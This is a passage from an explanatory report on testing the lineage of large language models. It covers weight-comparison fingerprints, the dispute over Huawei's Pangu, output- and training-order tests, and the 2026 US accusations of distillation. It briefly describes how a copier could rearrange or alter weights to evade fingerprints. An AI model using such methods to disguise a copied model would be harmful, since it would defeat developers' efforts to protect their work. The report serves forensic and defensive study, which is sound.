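The tool still labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" rather than a merge. Adding a second parent always improves the fit slightly, even for a model that isn't a merge, and the improvement for Monarch-7B was too small to show that it was one. The user also has to supply the possible parents, and an incomplete list can produce a misleading recipe. For a descendant of Monarch-7B, the tool gave Monarch-7B a weight of 1.000 when it was on the list, but gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44 when Monarch-7B was missing.

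### From pairs to family trees

According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a site with nearly three million model repositories, have no documented parent. Horwitz and colleagues developed MoTHer in 2024 and Model Atlas in 2025 to fill such gaps. Both reconstruct family trees for whole collections of models, using the distances between the models' weights and assumptions about the trees' structure.

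Distances between models' weights show which models are neighbours, but finding the direction of descent requires extra information. Suppose models A and B are close, B and C are close, and A and C are further apart. B is probably between the other two, but the history could be A → B → C or C → B → A, or B could be the parent of both. Assumptions about the family tree can help. If fifty models are all close to one model and further from each other, that model is more likely to be their common parent than the child of one of them.

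A developer who published a hash of its weights before a rival began training can show that its model came first. That means its model can't have descended from the rival's, but the two could still have a common ancestor.

Both of Horwitz and colleagues' methods have trouble with undocumented merges because a merged model has several parents and doesn't fit in an ordinary tree. They also can't detect distillation.

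| Method | Evidence | False alarms | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Positions of matching hidden units | Rate set by the chosen threshold | 21 models of 7 billion parameters, and four of 70 billion |
| HuRef, as tested by Li and colleagues | Directions of weights and of matrix products | None in two comparisons | Small models, and five descendants of Llama 2 7B |
| Chen and colleagues | Singular values and directions | Scores also reflect a shared training recipe | More than 110 pairs |
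| Seed traces (Li and colleagues) | Biases left by the random start | None among the small models | Small models, and five descendants of Llama 2 7B |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Four signals from sampled weights | 0 of 107 | 15 models against eight possible parents |

### The dispute over Pangu

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI used a much simpler statistic to publicly accuse Huawei of building its 72-billion-parameter model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Huawei had released the model on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, and TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025) dates the accusation to 4 July.

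In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks, which are called experts. A developer can "upcycle" an ordinary model into an MoE by copying its feed-forward layers into several experts and continuing to train. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from HonestAGI, argues that Huawei upcycled a model this way.

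The method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives a curve for each type of matrix, with one point per layer, and the method then correlates the curves of two models. For the four types, Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most correlations among the twelve models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves.

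Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models with known parents. The curves of Llama 3.1 70B and a version fine-tuned by NVIDIA were almost identical, as were those of Qwen2.5 7B and two fine-tuned versions. An upcycled Qwen model remained similar to its smaller parent.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. A former employee alleged that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

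In the known cases, descendants usually have high correlations, but an accusation also requires evidence that unrelated models rarely do, and that evidence is weak. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes separately trained models of different sizes. Chen and colleagues later found that the statistic's values for independent models overlapped substantially with those for models from the same series.

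Li and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives. After further training on children's stories, a small model had a correlation of 0.950 with a model that had started from a different seed, which is higher than Pangu's average of 0.927. After further training on computer code, a true descendant had a correlation of only 0.489 with the model it came from. These were 12-layer models, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might not work below a billion parameters. The errors may therefore be less common in models as large as Pangu, but they show that a correlation of 0.927 doesn't by itself prove that one model came from another.

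The usual significance calculation for a correlation doesn't help much either, because it treats the layers as independent observations. The curves tend to change gradually from one layer to the next, so they contain less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Yoon and colleagues' method relies on this smoothness when it compares models with different numbers of layers.

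Chen and colleagues' singular-value score is similar to the standard-deviation method. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared weights, and because weights average close to zero, the square root of that sum is almost proportional to their standard deviation. The two methods therefore compare nearly the same curves for any one type of matrix. The newer score also averages in the feed-forward matrices, which may be why it separates the groups better.

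HonestAGI's result was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Both models' weights are public, so an investigator could look for stronger evidence in the positions of individual units. A clear match would be very hard to explain by a similar training recipe. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because long training could have erased it. Zhu and colleagues could still recognize Llemma after additional training, but Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many. Huawei could support its denial with checkpoints from the start of training, if it had published hashes of them at the time.

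## Whether lineage can be shown when weights are altered or withheld

The exact independence tests compare hidden units by position, which works only if nobody has rearranged the weights. Many rearrangements leave a network's outputs unchanged, so someone can disguise a working copy this way, and the tests will no longer find any connection to the original.

### Matching units by their activity

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this situation. It first works out which units in the two models correspond, and only then measures whether the models are related. In most recent language models, each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer computes two numbers from its input, called the gate value and the up value, and its output depends on their product. The investigator runs the same text through both models and, for each layer:

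1. matches every unit in model A with a unit in model B, using only the gate values;
2. matches the units again, using only the up values;
3. computes the rank correlation between the two matchings.

Suppose the gate values match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of A with units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of B. If B is a rearranged copy of A, the up values should give the same matching, and the correlation between the two matchings is 1. If the models are unrelated, the second matching should be independent of the first. Rearranging the units doesn't hide the copying, because a unit's gate and up weights have to move together or the model's output will change. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general but haven't proved it.

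The proof behind the exact test doesn't cover the agreement between two matchings, so a test based on that agreement has no exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked it on the same 21 models. For the 141 independent pairs, the results again behaved like real p-values, while every related pair scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. An investigator can treat a result of 0.05 much like an ordinary p-value. But 141 pairs drawn from so few models can't confirm an error rate of one in a million, so the tiny values are strong evidence but not literal probabilities.

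Zhu and colleagues simulated someone trying to hide a copied model's origin. They took Vicuna 7B, a descendant of Llama 2 7B, and replaced one feed-forward layer with a layer twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the original. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test linked the new layer to Llama 2 every time, with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Apparently a layer that learns to do the same job develops units that behave similarly.

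The test doesn't need the two models to have the same shape, so it can also trace individual layers. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, that is, by removing some of the larger model's layers and units and training what was left. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the smaller model's 28 layers with each of the larger model's 32, and linked two layers if the test gave a value below 10⁻⁴. With 896 comparisons, about 0.09 links would be expected by chance. The links show which layers Meta probably kept. The matching also shows which units Meta kept when it cut the width of each feed-forward layer from 14,336 to 8,192. These units came from all over the original layer, not just from its first 8,192 units.

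For older models whose units have no gates, the investigator trains a gated layer to imitate the ordinary layer in each model, then compares the two imitations. This gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and p-values between 0.36 and 0.77 for three unrelated pairs.

### Fingerprints against a determined adversary

HuRef, the earlier method that compares products of attention matrices, was also meant to survive rearrangement. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found changes to a copied model that hide it from HuRef but not from their own test. They add that nobody can list every change that leaves a model's output intact, so the evidence that their test is robust is only experimental, and a cleverer adversary might defeat it.

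Later work by Bin Adil and Aamir supports this caution. They cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim their own tool would catch a skilled evader. They recommend combining several independent signals, because a copier then has to defeat all of them. If a direct comparison of weights finds no similarity, but measures that rearrangement can't affect find a strong one, somebody may have altered the weights on purpose, which an innocent developer has little reason to do. Of the published methods, they consider REEF the most robust. It compares the two models' activations on the same inputs, but the investigator has to run both models on GPUs.

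A match is therefore still good evidence of shared lineage even when someone may have altered the weights, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the models are unrelated than it would be if nobody had tried to disguise the suspect model.

### Comparing answers

A developer can also keep the weights private and offer the model only as a service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test for this case that needs only the suspect model's answers. It relies on a fine-tuned model's tendency to keep producing the same words as its parent.

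The tester sends many short, random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and records the first token each produces. The prompts have no obvious continuation, because almost every model, related or not, would complete "To be or not to" with "be". The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two models give the same token.

No fixed level of agreement indicates descent, because heavy fine-tuning lowers agreement and unrelated models sometimes agree too. The tester also compares the suspect with control models that are similar in purpose to the possible parent but unrelated to the suspect. The verdict is positive only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. For example, the suspect might agree with the possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. If the true rates of agreement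 were equal, a gap that large would arise less than once in 10,000 tries.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of its positive verdicts were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs. True descendants may be rarer outside such a benchmark, in which case a larger share of the positive verdicts would be wrong.

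The method's weakness is that it infers descent from similarity. A small p-value shows that the suspect resembles the possible parent more than it resembles the controls, but this can have other causes, such as similar training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than a real descendant behaves like its parent. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that poorly chosen controls can also make the result unreliable. They assume that the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade the test. The method needs few resources and is useful for deciding which models to investigate further, but it is weak support for a public accusation.

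### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar data by testing for the random order of a model's training data. Alice, who suspects Bob of using her model, correlates that order with the likelihoods his model assigns to her training texts. Another developer could have trained on the same texts, but not in the same random order unless they copied it. The order must be random but need not be secret, so Alice can publish her data and method without giving Bob a way to fake innocence.

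Some texts are easier to predict than others regardless of training order, which obscures the effect. Alice can remove much of this variation by subtracting the log-likelihoods that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same texts. The best reference is a model trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Using a reference cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of about ten.

The main experiments covered models with 1 to 12 billion parameters that other developers had fine-tuned, 29 from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested what Alice could learn if all she saw was some text that Bob had published.

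| What Alice tests | Tokens used | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 29 fine-tuned Pythia models | 100,000 each | At most 10⁻⁸ for all but four |
| 12 fine-tuned OLMo models | 5 million each | Below 10⁻⁴ for all, and below 10⁻¹³ for all but three |
| OLMo 7B after 544 billion more training tokens | 64 million | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo 1.7 7B after 2.3 trillion more training tokens | 256 million | Below 10⁻⁴ |
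| Text from Pythia 6.9B, matched against the training data | 19.2 million | 0.0003 (median) |
| Text from OLMo 2 7B, compared with retrained copies | 640 | 0.001 (median) |

The four Pythia exceptions were all models with 1.4 billion parameters. The three with p-values above 10⁻⁵ had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their parents. Escaping the test in this way would therefore make a copied model much less useful.

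If Bob's service returns only words and not probabilities, Alice can estimate the probabilities from its answers. Even a rough estimate from a single query gave low p-values.

The text-only tests are harder to use. In the first, Alice counts how many eight-token sequences Bob's text shares with each batch of her data, and checks whether later batches share more. This test needs far more text than a social media account would post. In the second, she repeats the last part of her training several times with the data reshuffled, and checks whether Bob's text is more likely under her original model than under the new copies. This can work with a few hundred tokens, but the retraining takes a lot of compute. The OLMo 2 result used only two copies, and its p-values varied widely, with a quarter of the trials above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, the second test stopped working once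 Bob had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as Alice had used in training.

The test also exposed a probable mistake in a published training history. According to its documentation, Pythia 2.8B-deduped was trained on EleutherAI's deduplicated version of the Pile. But its likelihoods followed the order of the ordinary Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), so Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that the model had trained on that version instead. Researchers often use this model to study training, and the error would have been very hard to notice without the test.

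An outside expert can check such a result only if Alice reveals her training data, which many developers don't want to do. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that she disclose the order of just one part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Whether training order matters for memorization

These results seem to contradict what Pythia's developers found in 2023. They gave their models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted how often the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorized sequences were spread evenly throughout training, so they concluded that training order has little effect on memorization.

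Both findings can be true because the tests measure different things. A sequence counted as memorized only if the model got all 32 tokens right, and few sequences come close to that. If recent training makes each token of a text slightly more likely, the text will seldom cross the threshold, but the likelihood test still measures the increase. Choi and colleagues' memorization tests, which compare losses at successive checkpoints, also detect such small changes.

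The effect is also very small, with correlations between likelihood and order typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, order accounts for only 0.01% of the variation between texts, too little to see in a plot. With 10,000 texts the p-value would be about 0.16, which is not statistically significant, but with a million texts it would be below 10⁻²². A developer who wants to keep a model from reciting a text therefore gains little by training on that text early, while an investigator with enough queries can still detect the order.

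### The accusations of September 2026

Tests on weights can settle a dispute about distillation only if the student inherited some of its teacher's weights. A student that started from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher. For example, Zhu and colleagues class GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 as related, and their test gave a value of 10⁻⁶³ for the pair.

That exception doesn't help when the teacher's weights are secret, as they are in the largest current dispute. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI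 models*. They acknowledged that distillation is common in the industry but objected to the scale and intent in this case.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the details the agencies gave for each company. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models from mid-2025, and that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

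These details, like the evidence American companies published earlier, mostly concern who sent requests to which model and how they disguised them. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Such logs can be strong evidence that somebody collected a model's outputs. To show that a particular Chinese model was distilled, an accuser must also link the accounts to the model's developer and show that the developer trained it on the outputs. Even that would not establish how much the model gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

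Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organizations use the output of leading American models to train their own, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This makes the general accusation more credible, but a paper or patent by one organization doesn't show how another trained its flagship model.

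ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Moonshot's side had given a more specific answer in July, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of using Anthropic's model Fable to develop Kimi K3. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports the reply of Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still short for training a large model from scratch, but not obviously too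 short for fine-tuning an existing one on Fable's outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers objected that the US government had offered no evidence for the charge, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The September advisory added details about access, which partly answered the objection about evidence.

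### What could show that a model was distilled

Tests that compare outputs can pick up similarity caused by distillation, since a student learns to imitate its teacher's answers, but they can't tell distillation from fine-tuning or from similar training data. The web now contains a lot of text generated by American models, so even a model trained only on public web pages would somewhat resemble those models.

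The training-order test might do better. A teacher's outputs depend slightly on the order of its training data, so a student's likelihoods could carry a faint trace of that order. Training on similar data alone wouldn't produce this trace. The test needs records of the teacher's training order, which American developers have, and the student's exact likelihoods, which anyone can compute for a Chinese model with open weights. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested no distilled models, and a trace that is already faint in the teacher may be too weak to find in a student.

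A provider can also watermark its outputs in advance, but Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that further fine-tuning tends to remove a watermark that a model has learned from them. A student's developer would usually do such fine-tuning anyway, so the absence of a watermark would be weak evidence that the student wasn't trained on the provider's outputs.

The access logs could support a stronger test than either of these. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer a provider sent to a suspicious account is one of many that the model could have given. The provider can generate a fresh answer to the same prompt, with the same model and settings, and check which of the two the suspected student model assigns a higher probability. If the student never trained on the logged answers, or on anything derived from them, each answer is equally likely to score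 higher. The chance that the logged answer scores higher in at least 5,200 of 10,000 exchanges is then about 1 in 30,000. The test therefore has a known false positive rate, and it doesn't require retraining the student. An author can use the same reasoning to prove that a text was used, by choosing at random which version to publish.

Such a test would need likelihoods from the student, and complete records of the prompts and the teacher's exact version. It could miss distillation if the student's developer rewrote the teacher's answers or used only a few of them. A positive result would show that the developer trained on those answers, but not how much of the student's ability came from them.
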